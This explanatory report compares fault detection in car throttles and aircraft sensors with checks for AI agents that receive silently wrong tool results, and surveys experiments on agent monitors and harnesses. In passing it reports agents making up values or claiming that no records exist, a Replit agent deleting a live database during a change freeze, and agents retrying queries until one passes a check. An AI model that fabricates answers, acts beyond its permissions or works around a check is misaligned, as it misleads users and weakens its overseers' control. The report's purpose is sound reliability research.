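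Two faults together could defeat the comparison between the magnetic pedal sensors that Toyota used from 2007. The first is a partial short of about 200 ohms between the sensors' outputs, which would cause no fault code. It does no harm by itself, but it removes the independence that the comparison relies on. If a second fault then connected sensor 2 to the 5-volt supply, sensor 1's voltage would rise as well because of the short. Both readings could end up high and correctly spaced, and the throttle would open fully.

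NASA thought that pairs of faults imitating a pressed pedal were unlikely to explain the complaints. Only about 7% of possible voltage combinations would open the throttle wide without producing a fault code, while 86% would produce a code. Most simple wiring faults would also connect the wrong parts of the circuit to imitate a pressed pedal. For every pair of faults that did so, many similar faults should therefore have left codes. Warranty records contained 348 relevant codes, compared with 540 complaints that electronics might have explained. The engineers said this was not proof. The argument would be weaker if real faults favoured particular connections, or if owners had repaired many pedals outside the warranty.

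A driver who had complained to the regulator still had a faulty pedal from her car, and it showed a different weakness. The pedal was an older type with sliding electrical contacts. A *tin whisker*, a fine crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected its two outputs with a resistance of 248 ohms. In tests, the computer detected the short, turned on a warning light and entered limp-home mode, as it should have.

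After the engineers switched the ignition off and on again, pressing the accelerator quickly kept the car in limp-home mode. If they pressed it slowly, the throttle could jump to about 15 degrees and then open fully if the accelerator went all the way down. Releasing the accelerator still closed the throttle, but pressing the brake no longer did. If someone cleared the fault code, the warning light stayed off even though the short was still there.

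A likely reason is that the software accepted a wider range of gaps between the two voltages after detecting this type of fault. That range included equal voltages, the sign of a direct short. The check thus became more lenient after evidence of a problem. A harness that relaxes its rules after a tool result has failed them twice would have the same flaw.

The pedal software also learned which voltages meant "released". If a fault lowered both voltages while the pedal was up, the software could adopt the lower values as normal. When the fault cleared, it would then read the correct voltages as a press, opening the throttle by at most 10 degrees. Similarly, a program that infers rules from an agent's past tool calls can infer the wrong ones if the tool was faulty at the time.

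### What investigators and critics concluded

NASA found no proof that Toyota's electronics had caused the large accelerations and thought it unlikely that they had, but did not rule it out. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that the investigators had found no electronic cause. The known mechanical causes were sticking pedals and pedals trapped by something such as a floor mat.

NASA found ways for the throttle to open against the driver's command without leaving a fault code, a point emphasised by Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm critical of the investigation. The single faults that did so opened the throttle by less than 5 degrees, apart from the jump to 15 degrees with the shorted pedal. Larger openings without a code required either two precisely matched electrical faults or a software error that nobody had found.

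*CALCE Prediction of Potential Failures Risks in Toyota Vehicles Confirmed by NASA*, from the campaign group Center for Auto Safety, cites university researchers' estimate that the chance of a tin whisker causing a short was 140 in a million. That is a substantial risk across a large fleet, but the estimate is for shorts rather than unintended accelerations, and the pedal checks should detect many of those shorts.

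In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal Camry crash. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had testified that one part of the car's software controlled the throttle and also ran several of the fail-safes, so if it stopped, they could stop too. The verdict does not settle what caused other crashes, but Barr's criticism was that the fail-safes lacked the independence a monitor needs.

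### What ISO 26262 adds

E-Gas covers engine control, while ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, applies to safety-related electronics throughout a car. It starts from a *safety goal*, such as "the car must not accelerate unless the driver asks it to".

Each goal receives an *integrity level* from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in situations where the failure would be dangerous, and how easily the driver could control it. Boeing's grading of MCAS also depended on what people would do in an emergency. The Toyota study gives reasons to be cautious when judging how easily drivers could control a failure. Some drivers did not seem to know that they could shift into neutral. Others may have pumped the brakes, which can use up the power assistance when the throttle is wide open. In one test without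 that assistance, slowing a Camry at 0.25 g took 112 pounds of force on the brake pedal.

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of a component's dangerous failure rate that its checks detect or control. If a sensor fails dangerously 100 times per billion hours and the checks catch 99 of those failures, the coverage is 99%. Engineers can calculate this only if they know how the component fails and how often, and few developers have such figures for an agent's tools.

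The system also has to detect a fault early enough to respond before it creates a hazard. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the longest a fault can last before that happens. Suppose unwanted acceleration becomes dangerous after one second. If the pedal check takes half a second, the system has another half second to reach a safe state, such as a closed throttle. An AI agent often has to detect an error before it takes a particular action, rather than within a fixed time. A false bank balance may be in the prompt for an hour without causing harm, until the agent makes a payment that depends on it.

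### End-to-end protection of messages

Sensor readings often travel through several computers before anything acts on them. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes software standards, specifies how to detect errors along the way. Under AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024), the sender typically adds three things to each message:

- A counter goes up by one with every message. If the receiver last accepted number 17, another 17 is a repeat and 25 means that seven messages are missing.
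- A checksum is a number calculated from the rest of the message. If interference changes part of the message, the receiver's own calculation will almost certainly give a different result.
- A data identifier shows which quantity the message contains, so that the receiver does not use a wheel speed as a steering angle.

The receiver may tolerate a few missing messages, but AUTOSAR advises a strict limit on checksum errors. An 8-bit checksum has 256 possible values, so about one randomly scrambled message in 256 will pass. If the receiver detects many errors on a connection, others may have gone undetected.

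Like a signature, these additions protect a message only in transit, so they cannot reveal a false value that the sender transmits correctly. The identifier also cannot reveal an error if the sender mislabels the data before adding the checksum. On Qantas 72, the unit that sent the values probably mislabeled them internally, and a checksum added afterwards would still have been valid.

The standard method relies on messages arriving regularly. If one is due every 20 milliseconds, the receiver can soon detect that they have stopped. AI agents call tools at irregular times, so the harness needs a separate time limit for each call. AUTOSAR's versions of the method for requests and replies suit agents better. They also identify who made the request and mark each reply as a normal result or an error. A harness that checked this mark would not treat an error message such as "Error 503" as a hotel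 price.

### Sensors that work but mislead

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. For example, low sun can hide a pedestrian from a working camera, or a metal bridge can return a radar echo that the software misclassifies as a stopped car.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors and try to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations. They might add a different type of sensor or disable the function in certain conditions. A second identical camera would help little, because the sun would blind it too.

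Many tool errors belong in this category. A search engine works correctly when it returns a popular page that matches the query, even if the page explains last year's tax rules. So does a customer database that returns one of two people called J. Smith, though the agent may need the other. No component is broken in either case, and the result will pass any format or checksum check. The remedy is to identify when the tool's results are misleading and change how the agent uses it, for example by requiring a customer number instead of a name.

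### How well the standards work

The standards are good evidence of what experienced engineers consider necessary, but little public data exists on how many accidents they prevent. Carmakers rarely publish their safety analyses or the number of faults their checks catch. AUTOSAR lists the kinds of fault each mechanism can detect, but the user must show that the detection is good enough for a particular car.

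The Toyota study does not fill this gap, because it examined one manufacturer's design from before ISO 26262 and did not evaluate the industry's standards or processes. It does provide some indirect evidence on electronic throttles, since complaints of unintended acceleration did not consistently rise when Toyota introduced them. However, complaints did rise with publicity, so they are a poor measure of faults.

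### The same layers around an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for an online shop, and the order service reports that a customer paid $400 for a $40 kettle. The car's defences have rough equivalents in the agent's harness.

| In the car | In the refund agent's harness |
|---|---|
| Range check | Reject a negative price or one above the shop's most expensive item |
| Correlation check | Compare the price with the payment company's record |
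| Level 2 monitor | Use a short program to calculate the largest refund that the payment record allows, and block anything above it |
| Level 3 monitor | Regularly submit a test refund that should fail, and suspend payments if the program approves it |
| End-to-end protection | Require each reply to include the request number, order number and time |
| Limp-home mode | Let the agent prepare refunds but require staff to approve them |

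The range check would miss the error if the shop also sold $900 coffee machines, but a check against the payment record would catch it. If the level 2 program read the price from the order service, it would approve the $400 refund, just as both levels in a car accept a false but plausible pedal signal.

The monitor also needs control over the payment. If the agent can call the payment service directly, it can still issue refunds after the monitor crashes. The equivalent of the Camry's throttle motor, which needed both processors, is a payment service that accepts only refunds the monitor has approved. A second language model could act as the monitor, but it might make the same mistakes as the first and would be harder to test than a short program.

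*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar set of graded responses, drawing on 55 studies of agents and related software instead of automotive standards. It lists 36 kinds of problem, including malformed replies, outdated memory and tool-output errors. The program it describes classifies each problem, selects a response, such as a local repair or a return to an earlier state, and escalates if the first attempt fails. In a case study of one programming agent, the program recovered from an error in the agent's reasoning. A separate check would still have to detect a well-formed false price before the program could choose a response.

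## How often sensors and software tools fail silently in service

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often readings are false. If one tool result in 1,000 were false, only about 6% of the alarms from Panthi and Abdelfattah's learned contracts would be real. If one in ten were false, about 86% would be real, and a harness could reasonably discard every flagged result.

### Aircraft sensors

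The ATSB knew of three cases of the data fault that occurred on Qantas 72 in over 128 million unit hours, an average of about one per 43 million hours. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from one per 15 million hours to one per 200 million. One unit had two of the failures, and the third involved a different unit on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. The ATSB thought only a small number of units were susceptible, so the average probably overstates the risk for most units and greatly understates it for those few. Only one of the three failures made an aircraft pitch down.

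Blocked airspeed probes are much more common. The thirteen events the BEA studied after Air France 447 came from five airlines, and according to FlightGlobal the investigators had incomplete data on about 40 more. Over the 28 million flight hours the ATSB gives for A330s and A340s, that is roughly one event per 500,000 flight hours. This rate is imprecise because the two counts cover different periods and some events probably went unreported.

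In the thirteen events, the longest continuous loss of valid airspeed readings lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Stall warnings sounded in nine, though the crews kept control in all thirteen. The BEA left out a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM because it had no crew report. On that flight, the pilots moved the controls so sharply that the load briefly reached −0.26 g, enough to lift anyone unbelted from their seat. The sample may therefore understate how severe such events can be. It may also miss the least noticeable faults, because crews might never have reported a false airspeed that left the autopilot on.

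Two news organizations searched the FAA's database of service difficulty reports for problems with angle-of-attack sensors. CNN's *Boeing relied on single sensor for 737 Max* (2019) found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment, about 14 a year. HeraldNet found more than 50 on US commercial aircraft in five years, about 10 a year. CNN's total includes frozen vanes, bad installations, and lightning and bird strikes, so it mixes silent faults with obvious damage. Neither count includes the flight hours needed to calculate a rate. Boeing's figure for stick shaker activations on the 737 is more useful here because it is a rate, roughly one per 10 million flight hours.

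### Fifteen public research databases

An API lets one program request data from another. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested the APIs of 15 public services that a research agent might use. They sent each one a query without a filter, the same query with the correct filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. The gene database NCBI, for example, requires the species to be in the search term, as "human[orgn]", and ignores a separate filter called "organism".

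Ten of the 15 services ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered query with a success status code. The table lists five of the ten.

| Service | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemical compounds) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI (genes) | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| Zenodo (research files) | 110,913 | 25,549 | 4 |
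| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

At five of the ten services, the count was only about two to four times too large. That is much easier to believe than a count of 2.9 million, which an agent expecting a few thousand records might question.

Dip and colleagues tried two other mistakes. When they requested more records per page than a service allows, six of the 14 services they could test returned a shorter page without an error. Three services dropped a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a bad year. In all, 11 of the 15 services had at least one silent fault. Some services rejected one kind of mistake but not another. ClinicalTrials.gov rejected wrong filter names but shortened pages without an error, and ChEMBL rejected a mistyped value but ignored wrong filter names.

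The figure of 11 in 15 is a share of services, not calls. An agent that always used the right names and values and kept to the page limits would trigger none of these faults. Research databases may also behave differently from other tools, such as payment or booking services.

### Commercial services and SilentProbe

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) investigated what makes a service fail silently. One service tested searches for people by job and company size. It found 28,417 people when the request used the vendor's own term, "vp", and none when the request used "vice_president". When the size range was changed from "51,200" to "51-200", the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 people, the same number as when the request contained no range.

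The test for each parameter consisted of one call without it, one with a valid value, and others with slightly altered values. If an altered value gave the same result as leaving the parameter out, and a valid value gave a different one, the service had ignored the altered value.

The researchers scored 219 altered values on services from 27 vendors. Silent failure depended on whether the rule for valid values appeared in the API's *schema*, a machine-readable description of what a request may contain. Excluding alterations that the service interpreted correctly, none of the 111 that broke a rule in the schema failed silently, compared with 44 of the 61 that broke a rule given only in the written documentation. Ordinary software can check a request against a schema, and a checking program in front of the vendors' services produced 110 of the 111 error messages.

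Only 15.2% of about 721,000 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions had a rule that software can check, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

Li and colleagues also gave ordinary tasks to twelve language models to measure how often agents make such mistakes. For one parameter, the documentation listed only one of the 18 accepted department names, "executive", as an example. The models chose an unaccepted name in all 88 attempts. Adding the department names to the schema reduced the failures to 0 of 89 attempts. For two other parameters, whose values were fully documented, the models failed in 9 of 178 attempts.

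In 94 longer runs, the agent ended up with an empty result. It tried another value in 11 of them and never found one that worked. When searching for information security staff, the agent tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

Tests with two other vendors produced no false empty results in 355 tool calls. However, one vendor's documentation listed only "used" and "new" cars, so models asked to find certified pre-owned cars searched for used ones and received plausible but wrong results.

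Li and colleagues warn that an overall failure rate would mostly reflect which services they tested. They used only inexpensive, read-only services on Monid, a platform they are affiliated with. They also excluded 42 of 135 parameters because even a valid value did not change the result. Some services may have ignored these parameters every time, in which case the study understates the problem.

### Actions with unknown outcomes

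Tools that change something can also leave an agent wrong about what has happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes eight ways this can damage a multi-step job. Suppose an agent submits a payment for an invoice and receives no confirmation. It may pay twice if it tries again, or leave the invoice unpaid if it assumes the payment worked. The payment service could prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and ignoring repeats, or by letting the agent look up the payment's status.

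Trofimov and Novikov examined how tools are described under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In July 2026 they contacted 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry. Of these, 4,838 returned a list of tools, 98,291 in total. Nearly all the rest failed to connect or timed out, which are failures a caller can detect. MCP has four optional hints for describing a tool, including one for whether repeating a call is safe. About 26% of the tools had none of the four. Excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools, the figure was 47%.

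Even a full set of hints would not give the agent a payment number or a way to look up a payment. Trofimov and Novikov did not call the tools, so their figures measure missing information, not failures. Some tools may ignore repeated payments without declaring that they do.

### Comparing hours with calls

Engineers count a sensor's failures per hour because it works continuously, but a tool runs only when an agent calls it, so the natural measure is false results per call. The survey of research databases gives neither rate. A similar test for sensors would connect 15 sensor models slightly wrongly and count how many still gave a believable reading.

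Ice blocked the probes on Air France 447 regardless of what the computers did, but the API faults in these studies occurred only when a request was slightly wrong. Their frequency in service is therefore the share of requests that contain such a mistake multiplied by the share of those mistakes that the service silently accepts. If 2% of an agent's requests contain a mistake and the service silently accepts 70% of them, 1.4% of calls return a false result. An agent that makes 100 calls an hour would then receive more than one false result an hour on average. Better documentation could halve that rate without any change to the service's code.

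Sensors and software tools are also held to different standards before they enter service. The unit that failed on Qantas 72 had met Airbus's limit on undetected failures. A public database usually has no such limit, and its operator can change how it handles requests at any time.

The most useful figure for an agent developer would be how often ordinary tool calls silently return false results, but success rates don't measure this. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), about 91 to 93% of calls were reported as successful when agents used ordinary tools, with or without a command line, on two sets of office tasks. The remaining 7 to 9% failed visibly, but any silent faults would have counted as successes.

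Large records of real tool use exist, such as *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers almost two million tool calls by coding agents working for real users. To estimate how often tools fail silently, someone would have to check a random sample of the recorded results against the truth. If 3,000 results all proved correct, the rate would be below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This check would be difficult for many calls because the file or web page may have changed since the call was made.

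### Incident reporting in aviation

US airlines must report certain equipment failures to the FAA, and European law gives pilots, engineers and others 72 hours to report listed safety occurrences. A single report can lead to mandatory work on many aircraft. The FAA required operators of several older Boeing models to inspect their angle-of-attack sensors after one report of a stick shaker activating during takeoff (US Department of Transportation, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*). After similar trouble on another model, it proposed adding heaters to sensors on 133 US-registered aircraft (AVweb, *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors*).

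Even with compulsory reporting, the counts are incomplete. Foreign airlines operate about 67% of 737 MAX aircraft and need not file these reports with the FAA, according to *Government Data Shows Airlines Have Filed More Than 1,300 Safety Reports*, a campaign group's press release on Newswire. The FAA told The Lever that some US airlines may file more than the rules require. A rise in reports can therefore mean more failures or more careful reporting.

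Regulators and manufacturers also have to act on what they learn. The FAA said it had known of earlier failures of angle-of-attack sensors and considers such incidents when it certifies aircraft, according to Insurance Journal's *Records Show Sensors Linked to Boeing 737 Max Crashes Vulnerable to Failure* (2019). It had still certified the MAX with software that relied on one of these sensors.

### Incident reporting for AI agents

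Existing reporting rules for AI focus on severe harm. A California law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, which would not include an agent ordering the wrong stock because of a false database result. The public AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and relies heavily on news coverage. Neither source records how many tool calls went right, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

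A report can show that an agent acted on a silent fault only if it includes the result the tool returned, the correct answer at that time and the action that followed. This evidence can be hard to get. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent later wrote that it had panicked after queries came back empty. If those queries should have returned data, the agent may have acted on a silent fault, but its explanation is weak evidence of what the database returned or why the agent deleted it.

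A company can collect better evidence if its harness saves every request and response. When a customer disputes a refund, staff can check whether the order service returned the wrong price or the model misread the right one. They would also need to check a random sample of refunds, because some errors are never disputed.

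## Experiments with AI agents given wrong tool results

Service records rarely show whether a tool's result was correct, but experimenters know because they introduce the errors themselves. Most of the recent experiments measure whether an agent notices a false result, and a few also test how the harness should respond.

### How often agents notice

Kraishan gave six models 24 multi-step tasks. In each faulted trial, a layer of code between the agent and its tools introduced one fault, and later calls worked normally. Another language model read the call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan did not tell this model which trials contained a fault. Its judgments matched a human's on 86% of a sample of 92 trials.

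Kraishan's detection rate of 58.8% for plausible wrong values, compared with 91.3% for explicit errors, overstates how well agents detect wrong values, because they also complain about correct ones. Kraishan measured this by applying the same judge to a call near the middle of each fault-free trial. When that call had succeeded, agents treated its result as a problem 26.8% of the time. (Some fault-free calls returned genuine errors, such as a failed login, and this figure leaves them out.)

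A wrong value raised the rate of complaints by 32 percentage points. If one tool result in 1,000 were false, only about one complaint in 450 would concern a false result, so a harness could not rely on complaints to detect faults.

Agents treated explicit errors as problems at almost the same rate whatever the type. The rate was 91.6% for timeouts and 91.2% for both missing tools and renamed parameters, although each calls for a different response.

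Kraishan also measured recovery, defined as leaving the files, bookings or other records in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, because the models' choices vary. Trials with a wrong value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, which is within normal variation. But an agent that reads a wrong bank balance and reports it to the user leaves the account unchanged, so this measure would miss the error.

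*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar gap between explicit errors and silent faults. The study tested five combinations of model and agent software on ten scenarios for each of 12 faults. On average, the agents passed between 8.6 and 9.4 of the ten scenarios for timeouts, server errors and refused permissions. They passed only 4.2 to 5.2 when a tool returned an out-of-date value, an answer to a different question or an empty result, or when two tools contradicted each other.

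In one scenario, a user asked for the most recent figure for India's population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five agents presented it as current, even though the result included the year. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. A harness could have caught this error by comparing the year in the result with today's date, without needing the correct population figure.

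### Asking the model to be careful

An obvious remedy is to tell the model that its tools may be wrong. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of silent tool errors, tested this with a broken calculator. Five models were given arithmetic problems along with wrong answers from the calculator, such as 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it, and most did far worse than they had without a calculator.

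Adding two sentences, which warned that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 23% to 53%. GPT-4 improved from 76% to 82%, while a smaller model, Command-R, did not improve.

Kraishan tried a similar instruction on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. It made no measurable difference, with detection of wrong values going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan suggests that checking results in the middle of a long task is harder than judging a single output. Another likely reason is that a model can do simple arithmetic itself and compare its answer with the calculator's, but has no second value to compare with a customer's order total.

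Instructions about honesty have also had mixed results. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined agents whose tools had failed to supply a value. Depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25% of cases. They did so mainly when nothing in the tool's response marked the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a status to report after a failure reduced the fabrication rate about tenfold.

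*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested a prompt that told agents to report when data was unavailable and never make up a value. Four models ran 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. The prompt reduced the share of runs with a fault that ended in a false or unsupported answer from 17.3% to 13.7%. Most of the improvement came from faults with an explicit error. An agent that believes it has all the data cannot report that some is missing, and when a tool returned partial data without a warning, the rate went from 38% to 40%.

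The results also seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. Kraishan compared three pairs of related models, each with one that reasons before answering and one that does not. The reasoning models' fault detection rate was 9.3 percentage points lower, although they changed their next action more often. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in detection. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, removing the agents' written reasoning raised the rate of false answers from 17.3% to 25.6%.

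These results may be compatible. Kraishan counted only the problems that an agent mentioned in its messages, so a reasoning model that noticed a fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers and compared each model with itself, so their result is better evidence that written reasoning helps. Developers still cannot assume that a reasoning model will catch wrong values.

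### A check based on counting

Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard, a harness that checks each tool result itself instead of relying on the model to spot false ones. In the main experiment, agents had to find how many of 400 invented catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a number, so the agents could not inspect the records. Each fault lasted for the whole run, so repeating a query gave the same wrong number.

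SilentGuard's main check is a *count identity*. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that fail it must equal the total. Suppose the catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 did not:

90 + 30 = 120

If the catalogue does not apply the quality-control filter, it returns 120 for the samples that passed and 120 for those that did not, although the two counts should add up to the total of 120. An agent that asked only for the samples that passed would see 120 and have no reason to doubt it.

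The harness sends the extra queries itself and repeats the test for each condition in the request. Like the ledger check on a bank account, the identity shows that something is wrong but not what the right answer is. Rules learned from past results rarely caught the faults here because they examine one response at a time. They flagged 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of those without.

A wrong count can still satisfy the identity. Suppose an agent asks how many records are in "batch_1", and the catalogue also counts those in "batch_10" because the name starts the same way. If batch_1 has 40 records and batch_10 has 15, the catalogue returns 55. When the agent asks how many records are outside batch_1, the catalogue returns 345. The two counts add up to the correct total of 400, but the count for batch_1 is 15 too high.

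The identity can also fail when the count is right. A record with no quality-control result might appear in neither group, or someone might add a record between two queries. Dip and colleagues found no such failures in a small sample of 25 queries to real services.

### Warning the model or withholding the value

Dip and colleagues compared several ways the harness could respond to a failed check. The table shows the share of faulted runs that ended in a wrong answer, averaged over seven models that anyone can download.

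| What the harness did | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warned the model and allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0–4% |

The warning alone barely helped, although the models noticed it. After an earlier version of it, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They still gave the number, apparently because the task asked for one. Permission to abstain did not help without the check, since a general caution that included this permission left 73.3% of answers wrong.

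Another comparison separated the effect of the evidence from the effect of being able to block a result. A second language model judged each result, with the figures from the extra queries in some runs and without them in others. Its verdict either went to the agent as advice or made the harness block the result.

| Wrong answers | Judge advised | Harness blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
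| With the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking failed when the judge had no evidence, because it could not identify which counts were wrong. When the judge had evidence but could not block, the agents still reported the suspect count in 77% of the runs it flagged. The monitor in a car likewise needs its own way to cut the engine's power.

Hiding the suspect number also matters. In a variant that left it visible but rejected it as the final answer, 8.8% of answers were wrong (24.8% for one model). In about half of these cases, the agent tried other queries until one passed the check, then reported its count, which did not answer the question.

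Three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had the problem. The model that gave the most wrong answers without protection responded best to warnings.

| Wrong answers under silent faults | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Count withheld | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

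A developer who tested only Sol might conclude that a warning is enough, then switch to Luna to save money and lose most of the protection. Warnings also made the models less accurate when nothing was wrong. Sol's score on fault-free tasks fell from 98.6% to 77.8% with the warning, but was 100% when the harness withheld unverified counts.

Telling the three models to run the count check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%. But their accuracy on fault-free tasks dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they mostly refused to answer.

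### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by getting agents to give no answer. In 95.8% of the catalogue runs with a fault, the agents said the count could not be determined, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On fault-free tasks, the open models were correct 84.9% of the time with or without SilentGuard.

Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how common faults are. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Unprotected agents would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of their answers wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks, SilentGuard would reduce wrong answers from about 220 to 22 and correct answers only from about 680 to 650.

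Agents can recover when a check identifies the mistake. In a test on nine real public databases, researchers gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Many databases ignore an unknown filter without reporting an error. SilentGuard compared each request with the database's published list of filters and, if it found an unknown name, rejected the request and returned an explicit error. For many of the databases, the list that came with the error included the correct name. With SilentGuard, wrong answers from the open models fell from 89.8% to 21.3%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

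The list did not help when the documentation gave the right filter name but the wrong date format. When the harness checked only names, every answer in this case was wrong. SilentGuard also changed the date in the filter and tested whether the count changed. That reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were correct, because the check could not identify the correct format for the agent to use.

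To find the limits of the count identity, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault after finishing SilentGuard's design and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that left the identity intact. The check also caught only 2.8% of false counts from a catalogue designed to give consistent false answers. Detecting such answers would require a separate source.

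Instead of withholding the count, the harness can recalculate it by another route. On the faults it was designed for, this automatic repair gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. On the new faults it gave 79 correct answers and 102 wrong ones, and it marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. When part of the database did not respond, for example, the repair returned a wrong count in 34 of 36 tasks, while SilentGuard withheld the count in all 36.

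The choice between repairing and withholding therefore depends on how well the developer can predict the faults. The researchers calculated that withholding was better on the expected faults only if one wrong answer did more harm than about 44 correct answers did good. On the new faults, withholding was better even if a wrong answer did slightly less harm than a correct one did good.

### When a second model helped

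The judge in the catalogue experiment was almost useless as an adviser, but Kaynar and colleagues had better results with a monitor that combined ordinary code with a model stronger than the agents. After an error appeared, the model watched each step and could suggest what to do next. Before the agent submitted its answer, the code checked whether the values in the answer appeared in the tool outputs and recalculated sums, averages and counts. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

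With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false or unsupported ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The code was important. An earlier version without it only asked the second model whether an answer was made up, and rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

Much of the difference from the catalogue experiment comes from the tasks. Most of the faults in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment produced an explicit error, and every task had another way to get the answer, so the monitor could direct the agent to it. In the catalogue experiment, every fault was silent and persistent, and the catalogue was the only source for the count.

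Kaynar and colleagues' monitor helped much less when tools returned incomplete data without an error. The rate of false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs, the monitor never acted because there was no error to trigger it.

In one run, an agent received half of a company's sales records and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The agent had added up its records correctly, so recalculating the total from the same records would give the same answer. A separate query for the number of records could have shown that half were missing.

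### Retries and recovery advice

Repeating a failed call is the simplest form of recovery. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the weakest of their five agents, which used Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how many of ten scenarios that agent passed.

| Fault | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 |
| Out-of-date value | 4 | 3 |
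| Contradictory results | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the same agent without retries passed five of the server-error scenarios here but eight in the main comparison. The improvement for refused permissions is also suspicious, since repeating a refused request does not usually get it approved. The simulated refusal probably applied only to the first call.

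Retries can fix a silent fault too, but only if it is temporary. In tests on tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, Dip and colleagues sent every call twice and kept the second result. When a silent fault affected only one call, agents completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 39.9% without the second call and 47.6% with SilentGuard. When the fault was permanent, the second call raised completion only from 25.6% to 27.0%. The second call also made almost no difference on the real databases, which ignored a wrong filter name every time.

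Sending every call twice also duplicated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run. A harness can avoid most of these duplicates by repeating only calls that read data.

An automatic retry also needs a trigger. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) tested agents that created reports and issues in GitLab, a system for managing software projects. When GPT-4o mini exceeded a limit on how often it could make requests, one automatic retry raised the number of fully successful runs from 21 to 46 out of 48.

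The retry rule did nothing when a tool falsely reported that it had verified the agent's work, because that reply looked like a success. Only 3 of 24 such runs met every requirement, compared with 23 of 24 when the harness detected that no verification had happened and gave the agent another turn. The report and issue were correct in all of these runs, so the failures were in checking the work or reporting on it.

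Gupta's main experiment compared two messages the harness could send when an agent tried to finish too early. One listed the remaining steps and gave advice, while the other neutrally invited the agent to take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini's rate did not change and GPT-4.1's rose by 1.1 points, but missing results make both comparisons inconclusive.

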